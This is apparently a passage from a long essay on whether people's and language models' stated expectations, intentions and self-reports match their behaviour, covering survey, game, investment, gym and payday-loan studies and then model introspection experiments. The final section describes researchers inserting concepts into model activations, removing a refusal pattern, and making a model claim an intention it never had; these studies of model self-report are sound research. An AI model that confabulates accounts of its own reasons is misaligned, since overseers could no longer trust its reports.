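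The review recommended such questions as a cheap way to promote good behaviour. A commentary on it, *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, argued that the studies were too prone to bias to support any public policy.

Later evidence favours the commentary. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, reviewed 43 randomised trials with more than 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06, or about three people in a hundred. The effect was −0.02 in the six trials whose researchers had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide or reshape a disappointing result, and 0.09 in the other 37. One of the six trials sent letters about screening to nearly 40,000 people in Britain, half of them with a questionnaire. The reviewers still consider the effect real but small,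 because it also appeared in the trials they judged least open to bias.

Trials of this kind may understate the effect of answering a question, because researchers usually count everyone who was sent the questionnaire, including people who threw it away. The trials also concern health, and someone who tells an interviewer aloud that she will help a charity may feel more bound by her prediction than someone who fills in a health questionnaire. For most surveys, though, the evidence gives little reason to fear that asking about an intention will much change the behaviour researchers later record.

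### Planning when and where to act

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has had more success by instead asking people to decide in advance when, where and how they will act, in the form "If situation Y occurs, then I will do Z." Someone who intends to exercise might plan to go jogging for 20 minutes tomorrow morning before work. Gollwitzer calls this an implementation intention, and thinks it works because the person notices the chosen moment more readily and then acts without having to decide again.

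An experiment by Henk Aarts and colleagues tested the first part of this account. Participants would later be able to collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half planned how to collect it, and the other half planned how to spend it. In a seemingly unrelated word-recognition task, those who had planned the collection responded faster to words connected with the route, such as "corridor". Eighty percent of them collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others. Their faster recognition of these words statistically accounted for the difference.

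Both groups made a plan about the coupon, so neither planning itself nor a reminder that the coupon existed can explain the results. But the task covered only a short time and a short walk, and it is much easier to plan for a corridor one is about to enter than for the next three months. Gollwitzer also co-wrote the favourable account in Prestwich and colleagues, and the effect of asking questions likewise looked substantial until researchers began to register their trials.

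A plan may also help an observer predict what someone will do. In *From Intention to Enactment*, Chinese students with more definite plans for when and where to exercise were more likely to report exercising later, even when the researchers took the strength of their intentions into account. Planning for obstacles made no separate difference. An interviewer who hears "I definitely intend to" could therefore ask when and where. However, the students reported both their plans and their exercise themselves.

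## Stated expectations compared with bets, investments and contracts

Ruth tells Tom she is 80% sure that Saturday will be dry. He offers to sell her a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if she is right. By her own figures the ticket is worth 80 cents on average, but she turns it down. Many economists would once have concluded that her refusal showed what she really expects. According to Manski, they often held that researchers should believe only what people do, not what they say. He looked for evidence behind this attitude and found little, mainly a 1946 attack on interviews with businessmen and some disappointing results from surveys that asked households how they expected their finances to go, in words rather than numbers.

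### What a refused ticket can mean

Ruth's refusal makes sense if she exaggerated and really puts the chance of a dry Saturday below 60%. It also makes sense if she reported her expectation exactly but hates losing money. If she buys the ticket, her expected gain in cents is

0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 32 − 12 = 20

She should still refuse if a loss bothers her more than about 2.7 times as much as an equal gain pleases her. Or she may doubt that Tom will pay. If she thinks there is more than a 25% chance he won't, the ticket is worth less than 60 cents to her, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

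Tom could learn more by giving her a choice between two free tickets, each worth a dollar if it wins. One wins if Saturday is dry. The other wins if she draws a red ball from a bag of 70 red and 30 white balls. If she prefers the weather ticket, she apparently puts the chance of a dry day above 70%. Tom can then change the number of red balls until she doesn't care which ticket she gets. She can't lose money on either ticket, and any doubts she has about Tom apply to both.

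This method still assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. That is reasonable for a dollar but often wrong for larger sums. Tom might think the chance of rain is only 20% and still pay $50 for a ticket that returns $100 if it rains, because he would then have to hire a tent. Someone who didn't know about the tent would conclude that he thought the chance of rain was at least 50%. Similarly, people insure their houses against fire because they would need the money after one, even if they think a fire is unlikely.

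Manski's own example comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and many experimenters have taken this as a sign that they care about fairness. Manski calculated what two kinds of proposer would offer under three different expectations about the other player. One kind wants as much money as possible, and the other cares equally about both players' payoffs. With $10 to divide, the best offers are:

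| What the proposer expects | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Even tiny offers have a 50% chance, rising to certainty at $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Tiny offers have no chance, and $5 is certain to succeed | $5 | $5 |
| Tiny offers have no chance, and only the full $10 is certain | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, including two who care only about money. An experimenter who sees a $5 offer can't infer what the proposer wants without knowing what she expects, or vice versa.

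Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct, so they only have to infer what people want. Manski finds this implausible. Labour economists disagree about how much a college education raises earnings, so there is little reason to think that eighteen-year-olds know. The assumption can also badly mislead researchers. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate how much college would earn them, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

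### Forecasting an opponent and then playing

Laboratory games reduce the uncertainty about wants, since the experimenter sets the payoffs. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had students play the same simple game 60 times against the same opponent. Each player chose Green or Red. One of the two earned these points, worth five cents each:

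| | Opponent chooses Green | Opponent chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Green | 6 | 3 |
| Player chooses Red | 3 | 5 |

If *p* is the chance that her opponent will choose Green, Green earns her 3 + 3*p* points on average and Red earns her 5 − 2*p*. Green is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.4. Before each round she wrote down her estimate of *p*, and the researchers paid her for accuracy. If *r* is the probability she had given to the colour her opponent then chose, her payment in cents was

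10 − 10 × (1 − *r*)²

Under this rule, a player earns the most on average by stating her true expectation. Suppose she thinks the chance of Green is 80% and writes that down. She gets 9.6 cents if her opponent chooses Green and 3.6 cents if not, or 8.4 cents on average. Writing 50% would earn her 7.5 cents whatever her opponent chose, so a player who disliked risk might move her answers towards 50%, but the researchers saw little sign of this.

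Players made the choice that fitted their stated forecast almost 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. When the researchers instead assumed that each player expected her opponent's past moves to continue in the same proportions, the players' choices fitted that expectation only about 55% of the time. So the stated forecasts gave the researchers information about players' next moves that the opponents' past moves did not.

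The forecasts predicted the opponents' behavior no better than the tally did, and slightly worse by the researchers' main measure. Players reported their expectations fairly accurately, but those expectations were not very accurate predictions of what their opponents did.

Players look much less consistent in harder games. Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker (2008), in *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, used 14 games with three options for each player. On average, people failed to make the best response to their own stated forecasts in almost half of the games. Their forecasts also showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves. For instance, a player might correctly predict that her opponent will choose the option with the best average payoff, then choose her own option the same way without using that forecast. Rey-Biel, in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in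 normal form games*, found more consistency in ten other games with three options, where 67.2% of moves were best responses to the player's stated forecast.

Some of these players may have disliked risk or cared about what their opponents earned, rather than wanting only the most points. Friedman (2019) found that mismatches between forecasts and moves were partly consistent with players not valuing money in proportion to its amount. A move that looks like a mistake could then be a sensible response to the stated forecast by a player with different goals, which is Manski's difficulty on a smaller scale.

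The players may also have had no single forecast. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, describe a man who bets a colleague a bottle of wine that his football team will win. During the conversation he puts the chance at 60%. On the way home he remembers that a top scorer is injured and lowers it to 33%, and he keeps revising it for days without learning anything new. They propose that people like him have a range of probabilities in mind and draw one from it each time they report an expectation or act on it.

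A simplified version shows how much inconsistency this could produce. Suppose a player wins by choosing a different box from her opponent, and there are two boxes. On 70% of the occasions when she thinks about it, she puts the chance that he will choose the left box at 70%, and on the other occasions she puts it at 30%. The chance that she draws one figure when she chooses and the other when she reports is

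0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

She would contradict herself 42% of the time, even though she acted sensibly on whichever figure came to mind and reported it honestly.

In an experiment by Wolff and Folli, 55 participants each chose one of four boxes and won €7 if their choice differed from that of a randomly selected person in an earlier study. They should therefore have picked the box they thought that person was least likely to choose, and they did so about 68% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers showed them between zero and 360 of the earlier choices, expecting more information to make them more consistent, but it did not. The researchers suggest that information contradicting a person's hunch may at first make her less sure, while information supporting it makes her surer, so the two effects could cancel out. They acknowledge that they devised this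 explanation after seeing the results.

Their next experiment was a fairer test of the model, because they already had the model when they ran the experiment. They asked people for probabilities, waited seven seconds and asked again without showing them anything new. People often gave different answers, and the model predicted when they would. But the researchers introduced the second question by saying they were interested in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some people to change theirs.

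Stating a forecast can affect how someone plays a game. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking for forecasts changed people's moves in one repeated game and made them fit theories of learning from expectations better, but only among players whose own possible payoffs were very unequal. Nyarko and Schotter found no such effect, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker found little. If the effect does occur, asking for a forecast before every move will make people look more consistent than they normally are.

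### Invisible dragons and partisan answers

In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. A visitor looks in and sees nothing, and the man explains that the dragon is invisible. When the visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to show its footprints, the man replies that the dragon floats. He has a similar answer to every other test.

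Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, discussed the story in his 2007 essay *Belief in Belief*. He noticed that the man always knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of his mind must anticipate an empty garage. The expectation the man states therefore differs from the one his behaviour reveals. Yudkowsky thought the man need not be lying, because he might sincerely believe that he believes in the dragon, or that it is good to believe in it.

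The man's excuses alone don't quite establish this. Someone who had always thought dragons float would also expect clean flour and say so just as readily. Sagan's man arouses suspicion because he mentions each property only when the visitor proposes a test for it. A bet wouldn't help, since he and the visitor would both bet on clean flour. To separate what someone professes from what he anticipates, a researcher needs a question on which the two would lead to different answers.

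American Democrats and Republicans disagree about matters of record, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and usually give the answer that favors their own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, John Bullock and colleagues (2015) paid some respondents a small amount for each correct answer. This reduced the gap between the parties by more than half, and by about 80% when respondents were also paid a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know. The researchers concluded that many people had been answering to support their party rather than to report what they believed.

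Later studies have found smaller effects. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* describes Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies that tried to reduce partisan cheerleading in survey answers through payments, appeals to honesty and other means. On average, these methods narrowed the gap between the parties from about 19% of the answer scale to about 14%. Payments for correct answers reduced it by about a third. Most of the disagreement therefore remained when people had some reason to be accurate, though a small payment may not outweigh the pleasure of praising one's own side.

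Even the answers that change when people are paid for accuracy may have been sincere. A Republican who is asked about the economy under a Democratic president might first think of how badly the president is doing and sincerely conclude that unemployment is up. If she stands to win money, she may think longer and remember how easily her sister found a job. Her answer then changes because she has formed a better expectation, not because she has stopped pretending. Payment can also lead people to look up the answer, or to guess what the researchers consider correct.

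A survey by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks gives clearer evidence of pretence. They showed people photographs of two presidential inaugurations and asked which crowd was bigger. About 15% of Republicans chose the obviously smaller crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration, compared with 4% of Democrats. Honest inference is unlikely to explain this difference, because people only had to look at the photographs.

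Graham found little sign that the measures designed to reduce such answers affected strong partisans most, as they should have if party loyalty explained the answers. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (PsyPost, 2025) reports another of his studies, which examined the months after the 2024 election, when Democrats and Republicans abruptly swapped their views of the economy. He found more support for a real difference in judgement than for the explanation the sudden reversal suggests, that people were cheering for their party. They may have been sincerely forecasting what the new president would do, or giving him credit for it early.

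### What investors expect and what they hold

People have more reason to take their expectations seriously when they invest than when they answer a survey. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six surveys of American investors and executives with estimates that economists derive from market data. These estimates are low when share prices are high relative to dividends, for example, because returns over the following years have tended to be low. The survey answers moved in the opposite direction, with people expecting high returns after prices had risen. Actual returns then tended to be disappointing. Money also flowed into share funds when respondents were optimistic, so people seem to have acted on what they said.

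One reply, suggested by the economist John Cochrane, is that when people say what they "expect", they may give extra weight to outcomes they would find painful. Suppose that in a slump an investor thinks shares will return 9% on average, but answers 3% because she is worried about losing her job and her savings together. In a boom she thinks they will return 5%, worries little and answers 4%. Her answer is higher in the boom even though her actual expectation is lower.

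If investors allow for risk when they state the returns they expect, that could explain why the two measures move in opposite directions. In standard theory, a full allowance for risk would make every answer equal the interest rate on safe assets, whatever the investor actually expected. Klaus Adam, Dmitry Matveev and Stefan Nagel tested this prediction in 2021 and rejected it. Some people may still make a partial allowance, which would be much harder to detect.

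The surveys Greenwood and Shleifer used couldn't show whether the optimistic individuals were the ones who bought shares. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* by surveying wealthy customers of the investment company Vanguard and matching their answers to their accounts. Investors who expected higher returns held more shares, but the difference was small.

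To see how small, it helps to have a benchmark. In a simple model associated with the economist Robert Merton, an investor should put the following share of her wealth into the stock market:

share = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is what an investor expects to earn on shares above the interest rate on safe assets. Risk aversion measures how much she dislikes uncertainty, and 4 is a fairly ordinary value. If returns typically vary by about 20 percentage points from year to year, the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. An investor who expects an excess return of 4% should then hold 0.04 / (4 × 0.04), or 25% of her wealth, in shares. If she expects 5%, she should hold 31.25%, a rise of 6.25 points. Giglio and colleagues found a rise of about 0.7 points for each extra point of expected return.

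If the stated expectations and the formula are both right, investors are very averse to risk. A response of 0.7 points implies a risk aversion of about 36. By the usual measure, a person that averse to risk would give up roughly 8% of everything she owned to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it, while a person with a risk aversion of 4 would give up about 2%. Investors disagree very little, however, if their portfolios are the better guide to what they expect. Two investors whose stated expectations are 10 points apart differ by only 7 points in their holdings. With a risk aversion of 4, the formula implies that their expectations differ by about 1.1 points.

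Neither conclusion is very believable, and the researchers found signs of a third explanation. How strongly holdings responded to stated expectations depended on how often investors traded, how much attention they paid to their accounts and how confident they were in their forecasts. Changes in an investor's expectations did not predict when she would trade, but when she did trade, they helped to predict whether she bought or sold, and how much. Many portfolios therefore probably reflect what their owners expected some time ago. The researchers also ruled out careless or inaccurate answers as the main reason holdings responded so weakly.

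The role of confidence makes sense on almost any view. An investor who says she expects 10% but would not be surprised to hear 4% has little reason to change how she invests her savings based on the first figure. She is like the man who bet on the football match, except that she has had time to notice her estimate keeps changing.

Investors who expect high returns from shares may also expect high returns from bonds, which gives them less reason to switch between the two. In *Correlated Beliefs*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) simulated people making decisions about saving, investment and housing. Shareholdings responded 21% less to expected stock returns when they accounted for how expectations go together than when they varied one expectation at a time. Applying the same reduction to the simple benchmark would lower it from 6.25 points to about 4.9, which is still seven times what Giglio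 and colleagues observed.

### Paying not to go to the gym

A person's choice of contract can reveal what she expects of herself. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) studied members' attendance records at three American health clubs. Those who chose a monthly contract paid over $70 a month and went about 4.3 times, so each visit cost them more than $17, although they could have bought a pass for $10 a visit.

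A $70 contract saves money over the pass only for someone who goes more than seven times a month, so the members seem to have expected to go more often than they did. In a small separate survey, people expected to go 9.5 times a month, more than twice as often as members actually went.

As with Ruth's ticket, the inference depends on what members wanted. Some may have been happy to pay extra to avoid paying at the door. Others may have correctly predicted their own laziness and chosen a flat fee so that the price of a visit would never give them an excuse to stay at home.

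Neither explanation fits how members left. Monthly contracts renewed automatically until cancelled, and on average members cancelled more than two full months after their last visit, which cost them $187. Members on monthly contracts were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members on annual contracts, although they paid more each month for the freedom to leave. They seem to have expected to cancel promptly and then failed to do it.

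### Telling naive people from aware ones

Economists often explain such behaviour by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Suppose a gym visit on Friday would take $10 worth of effort and later give Ruth $15 worth of better health. On Monday both are in the future, so she discounts them equally and wants to go. By Friday the effort is immediate. If she counts later benefits at only 60% of their value, the visit brings her 0.6 × $15 = $9 for $10 of effort, so she stays at home.

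A naive person has this bias but doesn't know it. An aware person has the same bias and foresees its effect:

| | Wants on Monday | Predicts on Monday | Does on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | To go | She will go | Stays at home |
| Aware | To go | She will stay at home | Stays at home |

A researcher who has only a gym's records can't distinguish between members whose attendance is identical. The obvious solution is to ask them to predict their attendance, but a person's answer may express what she wants or has resolved to do rather than what she expects.

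A researcher can also look at how much each would pay to change her own behaviour. Suppose a friend offers Ruth $2 if she goes on Friday. She would then go, because the visit would bring her $11 for $10 of effort. If she is naive, she thinks she would have gone anyway, so on Monday the offer is worth $2 to her. If she is aware, she knows that she would stay at home without it. With it she gets $15 − $10 + $2 = $7, so she would give up as much as $7 of later income for a $2 bonus. A person who values a bonus at more than it pays seems to expect that she will need it. Most people are probably somewhere between the two, aware of the bias but underestimating it.

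This method requires people to value such offers carefully. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered gym members some contracts that penalised going too rarely and others that penalised going too often. Many members accepted both kinds. Few people can have wanted to commit to going both more and less, so some must have misunderstood the offers or wanted to please the researchers. Accepting a commitment is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless other evidence supports it.

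Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, compared students' predictions with their choices about real work. The students transcribed blurred letters for money. They chose how many tasks to do at various rates of pay, sometimes for that day and sometimes for a later date. They also predicted what they would choose when the later date came, with a bonus for accuracy. The students chose roughly a tenth less work when they had to do it immediately. They hardly allowed for this in their predictions, which were close to the amounts they currently wanted to do on the later date.

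The students were therefore almost entirely naive about this bias. The accuracy bonus probably doesn't explain the result. It gave them a reason to stick to their predictions, which would have made them look more aware of the bias than they were. The experiment also avoids one weakness of the gym study, because the researchers recorded each person's wishes, prediction and eventual choice for the same work at the same pay.

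### Borrowers who expect to borrow again

Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers in the United States usually have to repay on their next payday. Many borrowers then take out another. Critics often suppose that these borrowers didn't expect to borrow again, and the 103 experts whom Hunt Allcott and colleagues consulted also expected them to be far too optimistic about getting out of debt.

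In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott and colleagues asked customers of a large lender for the probability that they would borrow again within eight weeks. The average answer was 70%, and about 74% borrowed again. Asking for probabilities avoids the ambiguity that Manski found in yes-or-no answers. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their chance of borrowing again, while the rest were right on average. The experts had underestimated how well people knew themselves, as with the renters in Morris and colleagues' study.

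The researchers also offered a $100 reward for staying out of payday debt and asked borrowers how much it was worth to them. To allow for dislike of risk, they asked the same people to value a coin toss for $100. Borrowers valued the reward for avoiding debt at well above the amount they could expect to receive, as an aware Ruth would with her $2 bonus. This suggests that they expected to borrow again and wanted help to stop. Members of Carrera's gym might have overvalued such a reward by mistake, but the borrowers' predictions independently support the same conclusion.

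Experience may account for much of the difference between these borrowers and the students. A payday borrower finds out every few weeks whether she was right, and being wrong costs her money. The students had no such history with blurred letters. But the experienced group excludes people who stopped after one or two loans, so the researchers' comparison can't show how much any individual learned. Experience didn't help the bridge players or the people over 40 who were asked about their projects. They were predicting something they hoped to achieve, whereas the borrowers were predicting something they wished to avoid, so a borrower who says "70%" is unlikely to be stating a goal.

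The averages of 70% and 74% show little bias in the borrowers' predictions, but they leave open how well those predictions discriminated.

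## Whether language models can report their own answers and reasons

A language model calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until its answer is complete. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which adjusts the numbers inside the model to change how it answers.

In some ways models are easier to study than payday borrowers. A researcher can put the same question to a model a hundred times in separate conversations, and it won't remember the earlier ones. She can change one word of the question and see whether the answer changes, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people. She can also read and alter the model's internal calculations. All this lets her check what a model reports about a single answer and its causes. (Reports about a model's general tendencies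 raise further problems.)

Models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people describe their own minds. A model can therefore give a fluent account of its thoughts whether or not the account has anything to do with how it produced its answer.

### Predicting one's own answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to complete phrases such as "Near the summits of Mount", and in a separate conversation asked what the second character of the response would be. If the model would answer "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model asked only for the answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and complete the phrase. They also didn't let the model write anything before predicting.

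The researchers fine-tuned a second model on the first model's answers, so that an outside predictor would have the same evidence. If the first model still predicts itself better, it seems to have information that its past answers don't contain. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples, then tested it on sets of questions it had not seen.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
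|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, but each model was better at predicting itself than the other was at predicting it, so general ability can't explain the difference. More training wouldn't have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples.

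The advantage depended on fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 32.6% accuracy, and models in general did about as well as a rule that always guessed the most common answer. Fine-tuning might have made the models' answers simpler and easier to predict, so Binder and colleagues compared sets of answers that were equally varied before and after training. They found the same result.

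Two further tests suggest that the models had learned more than a list of their own habits. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer will be "a". On predictions of this kind, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was 21.3. The training examples included only Llama's most likely answers, not their probabilities. In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another company's model, which also changed its answers to other questions. Without further training in self-prediction, it predicted its new answers with 35.4% accuracy and its old ones with 21.7%.

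Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with earlier stages of its calculation arriving at "Fuji" and later stages picking out the "u". A person can similarly find out how she would finish a proverb by starting to say it under her breath. Self-simulation counts as privileged access in the experimental sense, because a second model that has seen only the first model's answers can't run the first model's calculations. But it wouldn't enable the model to explain why it answers "Fuji".

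Self-simulation would also explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable. To simulate these responses, they would have to work out hundreds of words internally before giving a one-word prediction.

Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, though the two models may have relied on different information.

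### Comparing a model with its near twin

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly because the two models were trained on different data and behave differently. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared almost identical models. They did no fine-tuning and tested 21 open models, whose probabilities anyone can read. Some were versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

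A model assigns some probability to every sentence, so its preference between "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" can be measured directly:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

If the model makes the first sentence a thousand times as probable as the second, its direct preference is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. A model with privileged access should give replies that match its own direct preferences more closely than they match its twin's.

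Across 294 pairs of sentences, a model's replies matched its twin's preferences about as well as its own. The correlation between replies and preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The models usually judged the sentences correctly by both methods, so they evidently understood the question. The result was the same in a second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text. It held even for random strings of words, where no correct answer could push all the models towards agreement.

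This is good evidence that asking a model about grammar doesn't reveal the probabilities it uses when it writes. It is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English. Someone answering it as Evans described would think about the sentences rather than herself. A model that did the same would be answering properly, and there would be no special reason to expect its replies to match its own probabilities.

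The twins also complicate Binder's result. If Llama predicts itself by running its own calculation, a near copy running nearly the same calculation should predict Llama nearly as well. If Llama's advantage disappeared when the outside predictor was a twin, that would therefore be consistent with self-simulation, but the advantage would no longer distinguish self-knowledge from similarity to the model being predicted.

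Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without fine-tuning predicted themselves better, on average across four tasks, than other models predicted them. Chance would produce a margin this large about 2% of the time. The models had to predict a particular word of their response, predict what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which wording of a question had produced a response, and guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of themselves.

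The comparison did not control for how similar the models were. Some of the tasks were also poor tests of self-knowledge. Nearly every model scored above 90% at guessing the secret word, and a model asked to predict its first word can ignore the request for a prediction and answer the original question. Binder's questions were designed to prevent this.

The ethical dilemmas are more interesting because the model had to predict the result of reasoning it hadn't yet done. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking the model what it would decide after reflection may simply have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread attention more evenly over the text, and they themselves suggest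 that this produced a broader analysis.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Desmurget's patients could report a wish to move but could not tell that an electrode had caused it. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, asked in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* whether the company's Claude models could notice similar interference.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when he asked it to tell him about bread, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. He told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the bread pattern while the model answered.

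A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Without the requirement about order, a model might write the word "bread" and then infer from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was inserted at the most effective layer and strength. Anthropic's released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an insertion.

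The model failed in several ways. It usually didn't notice weak insertions, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. After Lindsey inserted "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

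An insertion might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by inserting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude didn't say yes more often. Smaller models can fail the same check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, insertions raised the probability of "yes" just as much for "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for the question about inserted thoughts.

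In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts and harder control questions. At one setting, insertions led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted thoughts more often than this at the same setting, so the researchers still think it detected something. At many other settings, however, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an insertion as to say that it had received one itself.

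Qwen reported an inserted thought on up to 53.9% of trials and Llama on up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither model reported one on trials without an insertion, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Even with no false reports in 30 trials, Qwen's actual rate of false reports could be nearly 10%.

The models were much worse at saying what the thought was about. Neither named the right concept on more than 14% of trials at any layer, and about three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If Qwen had partly detected the concept, it should have made related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model does detect that something is odd but then makes up what it was, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. This matters for reports of intentions, which are of little use unless they say what the intention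 is.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the distinction by tracing the calculations inside an open model, Gemma. Some of its internal features respond to a disturbance and switch off others that would otherwise produce a "no". Naming the inserted concept depends on largely different calculations in later layers. A model can tell whether a concept has been inserted only after it has trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that training, Gemma reported an inserted concept about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

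Part of that later training teaches models to refuse requests and, apparently, to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activation pattern linked to refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its rate of false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial may therefore depend more on how it has learned to talk about itself than on what its activations contain.

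A model's reports about its earlier states can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept while a model processed the start of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model whether a concept had been inserted. When they asked without any explanation, the insertion raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they first gave the model a document explaining how it could have access to its earlier states, the insertion raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

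A vaguer question preceded by meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84%, so the improvement with the explanatory document may not mean that the model learned from it how to introspect. For one larger model, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Anyone who tried a single wording could have concluded that these models detect insertions well or that they can't detect them at all.

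This model could also often pick the inserted concept from a list of nine. It was almost always right about "programming" and never about "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has information about which concept was inserted. Lederman and Mahowald object that inserting a concept makes a model more likely to choose the matching word anyway, just as a person who has been humming a tune may pick it from a list without having noticed they were humming.

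Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models can tell an insertion from any other unusual state. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. The three researchers therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported insertions on these trials, even after the researchers had told them to distinguish insertions from the effects of the prompt. The researchers could not test Claude, because people outside Anthropic can't alter its activations.

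Noticing that something is unusual may still be a kind of self-knowledge. A woman who feels dizzy has learned something about herself even if she can't tell whether somebody drugged her drink or she stood up too fast. But Singh and colleagues think that only evidence about how a model is organised inside could show that it represents its own states. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its report would be accurate and based on information that nobody could get from the conversation, but few people would say that the program was examining its own mind.

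Singh and colleagues also cast doubt on studies that seemed to show a model could read its own activations. In those studies, researchers had sorted texts into groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and found that it could sort new texts correctly. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the words of the texts did as well or better. When they changed the task so that the wording no longer indicated the group, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

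Lindsey also tested how Claude judges whether it meant to say something. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude typically called the word an accident. But if he also inserted the pattern for that word into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as its own and explain why it had said it.

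The experiment resembles the card trick in the choice blindness studies, except that Claude usually noticed the swap until Lindsey altered its earlier activations. Its answer therefore depended on those activations as well as on the visible text. This is some evidence both that the model can consult something like a prior intention and that a researcher can make it claim an intention it never had.

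### Reporting what influenced an answer

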